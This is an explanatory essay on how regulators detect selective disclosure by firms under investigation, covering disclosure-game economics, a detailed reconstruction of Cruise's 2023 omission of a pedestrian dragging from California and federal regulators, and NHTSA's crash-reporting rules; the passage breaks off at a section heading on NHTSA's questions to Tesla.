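# How regulators detect selective disclosure by technology firms under investigation

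## What is selective disclosure, and why is it hard to detect?

Selective disclosure is the practice of giving an authority evidence that is true as far as it goes while leaving out facts that would change its judgement. It matters because regulators produce little of their own evidence. A carmaker logs its vehicles' crashes, a drug company runs its own trials, and the agency that has to decide whether the product is safe mostly reads what the firm sends. Anyone overseeing AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, faces the same dependence. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the labs themselves have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. (In US securities law the phrase has a narrower meaning: a company tipping off favoured investors before it tells the public.)

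### Six ways to tell part of the truth

The practice takes at least six forms, and a single case can involve several of them.

- Omission: a company reports a braking fault and does not mention the injuries that followed.
- A curated extract: a company shows investigators a clip in place of the whole recording, as California officials accused the driverless-car firm Cruise of doing in 2023.
- A late report: an accurate crash report arrives a month after the agency has renewed the firm's permit.
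- A summary in place of raw data: a drug company submits a trial's average results and keeps back the record of each patient, where the side effects cluster in one age group.
- Heavy redaction: a test report arrives with its failure rates blacked out.
- Failure to create or keep a record: tobacco-industry lawyers organised "caution in writing" seminars, according to *INDRA* (2026), a paper on a search tool for corporate archives. An agency cannot demand a memo that nobody wrote.

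Selective disclosure does not require a lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) distinguishes it from fraud using the example of a diamond seller. If the diamond weighs one ounce, the seller can truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing. Saying that it weighs two ounces is fraud. A law against fraud prohibits the lie but does not control how much of the truth the seller tells. Some real cases have elements of both selective disclosure and fraud. Volkswagen's test readings were genuine, but they came from diesel cars whose software ran the emission controls properly during the official test and weakened them on the road.

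Selective disclosure also differs from a lawful claim of confidentiality, in which the firm gives the material to the agency but asks it to keep the material from the public, usually as confidential business information. The agency still sees everything, but it loses the help of outsiders, such as a rival's engineer or an academic, who might have spotted a problem. Firms also redact documents that they must publish. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, cites research showing that companies frequently redact contracts in their filings with the US securities regulator.

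It is hard to tell a legitimate secret from an embarrassing one. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) counted information as proprietary if its release could change the firm's future earnings. A damning safety result meets that test because publishing it would reduce sales, so commercial harm alone cannot justify a redaction. Whoever reviews the redaction has to ask whether the harm would come from rivals copying the firm or from customers and officials learning the truth.

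Intent causes even more argument. A gap in the file looks the same whether the firm hid the missing test, lost it, never ran it or honestly thought it irrelevant. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, modelled investors who cannot tell whether a manager has no information or is withholding bad news. They also found one situation in which withholding is exposed. If investors learn bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers evidently had that information already. A regulator can apply the same reasoning when a firm produces its recording of a crash the day after a newspaper reports the crash.

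An agency can usually establish that a fact is missing long before it can establish why, so it makes sense to define selective disclosure by its effect on the agency's judgement and to consider motive at the penalty stage.

### Control over what there is to disclose

A firm can do more than leave things out of a file. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the ways an AI developer could obstruct oversight into four types.

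Information generation means influencing which research is done and how. Information visibility means controlling who sees the results, both inside and outside the firm. Perceived information credibility is about how people interpret evidence of risk and how much they trust it. Information acknowledgement means avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

Most selective disclosure is a matter of visibility. Failure to create a record belongs under generation, and it is a worse problem, because even an agency entitled to every document a firm holds learns nothing about a test the firm chose not to run. Credibility and acknowledgement fall outside selective disclosure, since a firm can hand over everything and then spend heavily on persuading people that the worrying study was badly designed.

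Ezell and Bucknall argue from other industries' records and from AI developers' incentives, which is weaker evidence than a documented case at an AI lab. Their categories are a list of places to look. The paper also proposes seven groups of remedies: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges, and mandatory experiments, which are the only remedy aimed directly at tests that were never run.

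### Why silence should give a firm away

Economists have a surprisingly optimistic result about all this. Under the right conditions, a firm cannot profit from hiding anything.

Grossman used a box of apples to show why a seller who may not lie does best to disclose everything. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If the seller prints "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". The seller knows that buyers will assume the lowest number consistent with the label, and so does best to print the true number. The result holds even when the seller is a monopolist, with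 no competitors to expose what it hides.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), published the same year, reached the same conclusion using a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. One of its examples was a regulated firm facing its regulator. The firm can withhold data but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the decision-maker treats anything withheld as unfavourable, and the firm discloses everything relevant.

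Suppose every firm has a safety score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator assumes a silent firm has the average score of all silent firms. If only firms above 90 disclose at first, the silent firms average 45, so a firm scoring 60 does better by disclosing. Once every firm above 45 has disclosed, the silent average drops to 22.5, and firms between 22.5 and 45 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends only when every firm scoring above zero has disclosed.

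If this described the world, regulators could stop worrying. It needs a lot to go right, though.

To detect selective disclosure, a regulator must first be suspicious enough of what a firm leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders disclosed good news to receivers and withheld bad news. Senders accurately predicted, on average, how receivers would react. Many receivers were too trusting about what they hadn't seen, at least until they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Regulators seldom get such feedback. An agency that wrongly gives a firm the benefit of the doubt may not find out for years, if ever.

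Disclosure also has to cost firms little. Smith describes a standard model, due to Verrecchia, in which disclosure has a fixed cost, for example because competitors learn something useful. If that cost is equivalent to 10 points on the safety scale, firms scoring below 20 stay silent. The silent firms average 10, and a firm scoring 20 would also end up with 10 after the cost, so disclosing gains it nothing. This is a decent argument for letting firms submit trade secrets to an agency in confidence, which reduces the cost and removes their excuse for silence. Confidential submission is in tension with the limits on confidentiality in Ezell and Bucknall's list, but distinguishing secrecy towards the public from secrecy towards the agency would probably resolve this.

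Regulators also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a decision-maker who can absorb only a fixed number of observations, fewer than the firm has, so the firm reports the most favourable ones. If an agency has time to read only ten of a firm's thousand test reports, the firm will send the best ten. The agency can sensibly assume that the other 990 are no better than the worst of those ten, but even if it is perfectly sceptical, it will not learn how much worse they are.

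### When nobody knows what the firm has

The most damaging assumption, implicit in the apple story, is that buyers know the seller has counted. Milgrom admitted that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping that assumption but did not do so himself.

Dye's 1985 paper models a firm that may or may not hold evidence and has no way to prove it when it holds none. Silence can then have an innocent explanation. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) extends the model and describes how a seller with bad news can "pool" with sellers who received no news. A regulator likewise can't tell which silent firms are hiding bad evidence and which have none, so it has to judge them all the same way.

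The safety scores make it possible to work out how much firms hide. Let q be the probability, in the regulator's eyes, that a firm holds evidence. Firms without evidence are silent and average 50, because nothing is known against them. Firms with evidence stay silent if their score falls below some threshold T, and those firms average T/2. The mark for silence is the average over both groups:

mark for silence = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (T/100)]

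A firm sitting exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the mark for silence must equal T. Solving for T gives

T = 100 × √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

If q = 0.5, 50 out of 100 firms have no evidence. Of the 50 that do, about 21 score below 41.4 and stay silent. The 71 silent firms have an average score of 41.4, so a firm that scores 15 gets credit for about 41 by staying silent. The table gives the results for other values of q, assuming that the regulator's estimate is right.

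| Probability that a firm holds evidence | Firms hide scores below | Silent firms per 100 | Silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 32 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that going from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't reduce the number of firms hiding evidence, because more firms now have evidence to hide. But a silent firm now gets 24 points instead of 41, and its silence is far more incriminating. Fewer than a third of silent firms are hiding something at 0.5, compared with about two-thirds at 0.9. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same effect in a more general setting. For a given threshold, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to have information.

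Even a small doubt lets firms hide the scores of the worst products on the market. When the regulator puts the probability that the evidence exists at 0.99, firms can still withhold every score below 9.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of how real firms behave. Smith points out that managers often volunteer bad news, more than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. But Smith also suggests that Dye's model fits drug development well, because outsiders cannot predict when trial results will arrive.

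### Making silence informative

A regulator who wants full disclosure should therefore try to raise q. Announcing a suspicious attitude is a poor way to do this. Under Dye's assumptions, a firm that truly has no evidence already gets a mark of 41 or 24 when it deserves 50, and a regulator who assumes the worst without good reason punishes it further. A duty to create and keep records raises q by making firms more likely to have evidence. If the law requires a company to run a certain test, log the result and keep the log for five years, a company that says "we have nothing on that" is either hiding the log or has broken the rule. Honest firms also benefit, because the regulator can more easily distinguish them from firms that have something to hide.

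Selective disclosure is easier to detect when the firm has a single required test to report, but real firms hold thousands of documents. Dye's original model understates this difficulty. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) observes that disclosing any signal in that model proves that nothing else is hidden, because there is only one signal. A company with fifty test reports can hand over forty, and nothing in those forty shows that ten are missing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models in which unravelling fails because outsiders do not know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. Its example is a trader who presents a short track record when a longer one would include more bad returns.

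Officials can identify missing documents by checking what they receive against a complete list of the trials, crashes or tests that took place. If the list has fifty entries and the firm hands over forty reports, they can ask for the other ten by name. The firm could also leave entries off the list, so the list has to come from a source the firm can't edit, or the firm has to commit to the entries before it knows the results.

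A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee that firms will comply. Dye's 2015 paper models a seller who must disclose but can choose to break the rule, and who pays damages in proportion to the overcharge if an investigator finds out. If the expected damages are smaller than the overcharge, the seller's best choice is the same as it would be without damages. In a wide range of cases, larger damages even lead to less disclosure, partly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller discloses nothing. This second finding may not apply to regulators, since they are not buyers expecting compensation. The first should, because a firm benefits from hiding information whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

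### The cases nobody caught

Everything known about selective disclosure in practice comes from firms that were caught. These cases show which detection methods have worked at least once, but not how often firms omit information without being caught. They also over-represent firms that were clumsy, unlucky or had disgruntled employees. A detection method that appears in every famous case might therefore still miss most omissions.

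Estimating how much fraud goes undetected requires an event that exposes many firms at once, whether or not anyone suspected them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface. By comparing those clients with other companies, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any given year. The estimated detection rate depends on how fraud is defined, ranging from 0.29 for the kind that auditors detect to 0.52 for cases that led to enforcement releases by the securities regulator.

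Securities fraud is different from a curated crash video, so the one-third figure should not be applied to safety regulation. A true but incomplete answer is probably harder to catch than a false one, because every statement in it survives checking. The paper also describes its estimate of the undetected share as a lower bound, since even extra scrutiny does not find every fraud.

Safety regulators have had few events like the Andersen collapse, and the nearest is the tobacco case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that litigation eventually exposed what the industry knew, after devastating harm to public health. The archives now hold 2,936 documents that mention the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a training programme run by the industry's lobby group. *INDRA* describes the college's papers as never meant to be made public.

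## How did California regulators learn what Cruise had left out?

Regulators caught Cruise's omission within about two weeks. The company ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and belonged mostly to General Motors (GM). At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. Cruise briefed five sets of officials the next day, but the dragging came up in only one briefing.

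Most of the public evidence about the company's side comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of passenger services. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. In an appendix, the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But the car's software then mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over, as it was programmed to do, whereas an alert human driver would have stopped to find out what had happened. An account of the crash that ended at the first stop therefore left out the second movement, for which Cruise's technology was most clearly at fault.

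### What Cruise knew before the briefings

Cruise had evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. At least one contractor at the scene noticed blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. Photographs from the scene were in a company database by 2:23 am. The car's full video, 45 seconds long with nine camera views, was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28 am, when it had processed the rest of the car's data.

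Word first spread inside Cruise at 3:45 am, when its director of systems integrity told a Slack channel with 77 members that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. He had worked this out from remote-assistance data. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 am crisis meeting where staff discussed the movement. During the meeting, the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders about it, including the chief executive.

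Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 am. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and executives were intent on correcting them. They decided not to amend the company's public statement or show reporters the full video. One employee described the leadership as leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner". Press staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel calls that statement inaccurate, although the car did stop for less than a tenth of a second, according to Exponent.

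### Five briefings in one day

Cruise's staff planned to have the engineer play the full video at the 3 October briefings and then wait for officials to ask questions. They called this letting the video speak for itself. The officials included representatives of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

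| Time | Officials | What they saw | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 am | San Francisco mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | Part of the full video | No |
| 11:30 am | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| 12:30 pm | Public Utilities Commission, by phone | No video | No |
| 3:30 pm | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, as many as six times | Yes, after officials asked |

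The video failed because the engineer was presenting from home on a bad internet connection. In the NHTSA meeting, the picture kept freezing or going blank. At least two people told Quinn Emanuel that the engineer also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Cruise knew straight away that NHTSA had missed the end. After the meeting, one of its lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and predicted that NHTSA would have questions once it got the complete file.

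The evidence is less clear about what the DMV saw an hour later. The California DMV said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of Cruise's attendees remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer confirmed that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but it couldn't show which file he played.

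Cruise had also cut two shorter clips, of 4 and 12 seconds, and the agenda for the DMV meeting linked to the 12-second one. Both clips end before the Cruise car hits the woman, so neither matches the DMV's description, but a full video that froze at the first stop would. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video and that connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. If so, both sides may be telling the truth about what they remember.

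### The silence about the second movement

Cruise's team knew about the dragging before it met with NHTSA, so a bad connection does not explain why nobody mentioned it. While the team was preparing for the meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved after stopping. NHTSA's officials did not ask because they had not seen the car move, and Cruise's staff later marked the question in their notes as "not discussed".

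The conversation may even have given NHTSA the wrong impression. Several attendees recalled someone saying that moving the car while a person was trapped under it would be the worst thing to do. Some attributed this to the engineer and one to a NHTSA official. The speaker was probably thinking of the rescue, when firefighters needed the car to stay still. Three weeks later, Cruise's staff worried that they had never added that the car had moved.

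Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging in Summary of Self Driving Car Incident* revealed that Cruise's head of government affairs also left the dragging out of a written summary he emailed to the DMV's director at 8:28 am. The Cruise executive had not attended the two early meetings, but he belonged to the Slack channel where the engineer had posted.

At 12:13 pm, just after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". She called this a "bigger concern" than the DMV's questions. The message, which appears in Quinn Emanuel's report, shows that a senior lawyer understood that regulators had missed the vehicle's movement while there was still time to tell them by phone, but nobody called. Two other employees said, secondhand, that someone who had attended the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had missed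 the dragging.

Cruise also used technical language that described the car's movement but left out the harm. Two attendees recalled the engineer telling the DMV that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for a safe, controlled stop. Cruise used the same phrase in its written account to the utilities commission on 19 October. That account said the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of its lane, but did not mention that a woman was underneath. An expert could have worked out from this that the car had moved, but not that it had dragged someone.

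### The reports that asked for post-crash details

The omission from Cruise's written reports to NHTSA is the hardest to excuse, because NHTSA had asked for the missing fact. Its Standing General Order makes companies report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and the reports had to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the 1-day report. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a sentence saying that the crash had not damaged the car, but nobody raised the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm, and its policy required the deputy general counsel to approve it first. She had called the movement the biggest issue that morning and had written the "clued in" message less than two and a half hours before the filing.

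Some Cruise staff argued that the form covered only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". So did the employee who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting system, who was on holiday at the time.

The 10-day report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian's medical condition. One replied that there was none, meaning no news about her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident, so he refiled the old narrative with a statement that there were no updates. Cruise allowed him to refile without review if he judged that nothing had changed.

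Cruise filed the first version of its report that described the dragging on 3 November, according to NHTSA's later consent order with the company. GM had pressed for the change, but one of Cruise's lawyers still thought it unnecessary because the upcoming recall notice would include the same information.

### Why NHTSA had the video and didn't notice

Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 pm on 3 October, 57 minutes before it filed the 1-day report. Anyone who had compared the two that afternoon would have found the omission. NHTSA has said that it discovered the missing details after viewing the video, which it had requested, but it has not said when. The earliest sign in Quinn Emanuel's account that NHTSA had noticed is from 13 October, when a NHTSA official told Cruise that the dragging in the video had worried many people at the agency. NHTSA may have noticed days earlier, so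 the delay could be anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

Several things made the footage easy to overlook. NHTSA's officials had little reason to watch it again because they thought they had already seen it. Two of them had ended the meeting by remarking that the video was worth a thousand words. The recording has no sound, and the dragging appears in one of nine panes. Cruise's narrative also ended at the first impact, so a reader checking it against the footage might well have stopped watching there.

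Some of Cruise's own staff missed the dragging too. The vice president who briefed the mayor's office said she first noticed the second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser, and did not realise it meant dragging. The chief legal officer watched the officials' reactions instead of the screen during the DMV meeting and, by his account, left without knowing about the dragging.

The second movement was easy to see when the footage played properly, as it did in the afternoon meeting with the city. Two Cruise employees saw the footage for the first time there. One found the movement "very obvious", and the other compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning".

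The decision-maker in Milgrom's model can absorb only a few of a firm's many observations, but NHTSA had only one 45-second video to review. It apparently lacked a routine for checking a firm's narrative against its footage as soon as both arrived. Such a check would take a few minutes per crash, though it would miss anything the cameras did not record and any footage the firm did not send.

### How the news reached the DMV

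San Francisco's officials learned that the car had dragged the woman because they saw the whole video and could replay it. After the first showing, a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. The staff answered every question truthfully, and probably would have done so in the other meetings if anyone had known what to ask.

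The news then spread through city government. By 4 October, Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. Forbes published this on 6 October.

The DMV said in its suspension order that it learned of the movement only "via discussion with another government agency". It did not name the agency, and no public source does. According to MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)*, the department also refused a public request for its emails and reports on the crash, saying they were licensing investigation files.

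One of the San Francisco agencies is the most likely source. The agencies had discussed the dragging openly with Cruise on the first day, and the Board of Supervisors had heard about it by the second. NHTSA could also have been the source, since it had the full video. NHTSA and city staff met in the weeks after the crash to discuss how pedestrians could report such incidents, according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*.

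The utilities commission is unlikely to have been the DMV's source, because it did not receive the full video until 19 October. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), by a commission analyst, describes a meeting on 11 October at which DMV staff said they were trying to get a longer video from Cruise. On that occasion, at least, the DMV was passing information to the commission.

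In a letter of 10 October, the DMV had already requested footage from nine camera views, running from 60 seconds before the impact to the moment when police told Cruise's remote operator to disable the car. It is difficult to satisfy such a specific request with a selected clip, because officials can check the footage they receive against the request.

Cruise did not hand over the footage by the deadline. On 13 October it showed the DMV a new nine-minute recording with six camera views. Quinn Emanuel notes that it lacked the low front views, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. The omission may not have been evasive, since Cruise's staff had discussed technical problems with producing a longer nine-camera version. DMV officials were still suspicious, and one said that this was not the video they had seen before and asked where the nine-camera view was. Cruise uploaded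 the 45-second version that day. Three days later, officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol accused the company of misleading them, and a Highway Patrol official said that Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about.

A conversation between agencies takes almost no effort, and here it revealed the omission in about a week. But it worked because Cruise had given different agencies different evidence. If the connection had also failed at 3:30 pm, the agencies could have compared notes and found no discrepancy. The information sharing was also haphazard. The utilities commission learned on 11 October that the DMV wanted more footage, but it still waited for Cruise's reply to its own data request, which arrived on the last permitted day.

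The DMV could also have discovered the dragging without help from another agency. At 6:56 am on the first morning, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that a bystander's video on social media showed where the car ended up. Anyone who compared that video with Cruise's footage of the impact could see that the car had moved. After the suspension, the engineer called it "predictable" that the DMV would work out what had happened.

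### What the two state agencies accused Cruise of

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. It suspended the commercial permit on two grounds. It had decided that the cars were not safe for the public, because the second movement suggested that they might respond badly to any collision with a pedestrian, and it had found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In the order on the testing permit, the DMV accused Cruise of an omission that "puts the safety of the public at risk".

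Cruise might have lost its permits over the dragging even if the company had reported it at once, so the suspension was not purely a penalty for the omission. Quinn Emanuel's summary of the DMV's legal grounds covers only the testing order and leaves out the more serious charge of misrepresentation.

The DMV had relied heavily on the meeting. California's crash form for driverless cars has a section for a written narrative, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and the car in the crash was operating under the commercial permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, the state required a fuller account of crashes involving test cars than of crashes involving cars carrying paying passengers.

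On 1 December, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) required the company to show why it should not face sanctions. According to the commission, Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days and then claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information", including the full video. The commission had received that video only in response to a formal request.

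The two sides disagree about the phone call on 3 October. Kong stated under penalty of perjury that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and that he did not offer to share any footage. The representative says he did offer, and Cruise's internal messages from later in October support him. Some of them predate the dispute, so they deserve some weight. Even if Kong turned down a video, the account she had just heard gave her no reason to want it.

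The commission's rules prohibit misleading it, and it interprets them to cover omitting essential facts, even unintentionally. It therefore did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The case ended in the maximum penalty, according to CBT News' *California regulators impose maximum penalties on GM Cruise for withholding accident information*.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead them?

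Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city on the day it supposedly hid it from the DMV. Anyone planning a cover-up would have expected the agencies to talk. Quinn Emanuel also argued that relief after the DMV meeting does not prove there was a plan beforehand.

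Both points are reasonable, but they address only whether Cruise's staff planned to hide the dragging. Staff could have had no such plan and still have decided not to point it out once they saw that officials had missed it. The 12:13 pm message and the report filed that afternoon are at least consistent with this.

The investigation had limits too. The lawyers who conducted it worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Since GM had pushed Cruise to correct its NHTSA report, those conversations would show who understood the problem and when.

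Bryant Walker Smith also questioned the lack of interviews with some potential witnesses, who were no longer available after Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Quinn Emanuel said that it did not need them. That is hard to accept for two remote operators. According to notes from an earlier internal review, one described being able to "see and hear the bumps" and the other saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. Their accounts might have shown whether anyone at Cruise understood that night what had happened.

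His other complaints were about disclosure to the public. He considered Cruise's treatment of reporters the worst part of the episode and thought the deception had become intentional at some point. He also objected to heavy redactions in the engineering appendix, which hide even the number of exterior views the car can record. Cruise may have had a commercial reason for some redactions, but that one is hard to defend because the main report discusses a nine-camera video.

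Federal prosecutors reached a different conclusion about intent. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets set conditions. In reaching the agreement, prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the findings, even though its report had found no intent to deceive.

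The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Quinn Emanuel was writing in January 2024, before it had finished reviewing documents, and focused mostly on what individual employees intended in meetings. The prosecutors accepted that technical problems had interrupted the video. Their charge concerned the written report, which they could compare with NHTSA's written demand for post-crash details, whereas they had no comparable text for what Cruise's staff should have volunteered on a video call. An intent to "influence" an investigation may also be easier to show than a plan to deceive. Cruise's admission is still strong evidence, although companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, and no court examined what each person at Cruise had intended.

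## How do police, school and vehicle records expose gaps in crash reports?

In the Cruise case, NHTSA had both the company's report and its video, and only had to compare them. Crashes that a company reports months late or not at all are harder to notice, because NHTSA has nothing to compare until it finds a record from another source, such as a police officer, a local newspaper or a school bus camera. Sometimes the only other record is the data stored in the crashed car.

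### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because it had few timely sources of crash reports, and the reports it received varied between carmakers. The order binds about 100 named companies and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving within certain limits. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it constantly.

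The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the driver had grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact.

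| Result of the crash | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away only | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems, no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser property damage, automated driving systems only | Monthly, for all crashes | Monthly, with some minor crashes exempt |

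The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company learns of it. If the company later learns something materially new about a serious crash, it has until the 15th of the following month to file an update.

In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA defended the longer deadline on the grounds that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often did not start for several days. That seems reasonable, since there is little point in rushing a report that nobody will act on for days.

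A more worrying change is that companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare, a requirement NHTSA dropped as a burden. An investigator can prove that a report of no crashes is false, but a company's silence is harder to challenge because it can have an innocent explanation.

NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, unless one of them has materially different information. It found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused its staff. But the duplicates also gave NHTSA two accounts to compare, and the companies themselves now judge whether their information is materially different.

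### Crashes that never reach NHTSA

The order defines "notice" of a crash broadly enough to include news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company must report these allegations even if it hasn't verified them, but it doesn't have to report crashes it never hears about.

This happens often with Level 2 systems, because private owners drive most of the cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while others receive detailed data almost immediately. A carmaker with good telemetry (data its cars transmit automatically) will therefore report more crashes than an equally safe rival with poor telemetry, so the rule unintentionally favors companies that know less about their cars' crashes.

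A severe crash can also destroy the telemetry equipment that would have reported it, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They cited an account of several fatal crashes in which this reportedly happened. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damaged communication systems may prevent it from capturing some events. Police and reporters usually document a fatal crash, so the manufacturer should hear about it eventually, but perhaps only after weeks or through a lawsuit.

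The order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size either. Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek. Electrek thinks Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than any rival's, so the count alone doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

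Mileage would also help NHTSA notice missing reports. If a company's cars drove twice as far this year and it reported half as many crashes, either the software improved greatly or some reports are missing. NHTSA could not see this pattern in the data it routinely collects.

NHTSA had rejected calls for mileage data three weeks before the senators wrote. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and said it could request mileage during an investigation. Such requests can help once an investigation is open, but they don't help NHTSA decide whether to open one.

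NHTSA says it reviews police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that companies report the crashes they should. But it declined to require independent verification, saying this would delay reports and increase the burden on companies. Delay is a fair objection to verifying reports before companies file them, but a weaker objection to auditing a sample afterwards.

NHTSA has modest resources for checking crash reports. It expects about 9,600 submissions a year and says most reviews take around 15 minutes. At that rate, initial screening would take about 2,400 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job, and cost roughly $257,000. The companies spend about 19,000 hours on the reports.

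### NHTSA's questions to Tesla
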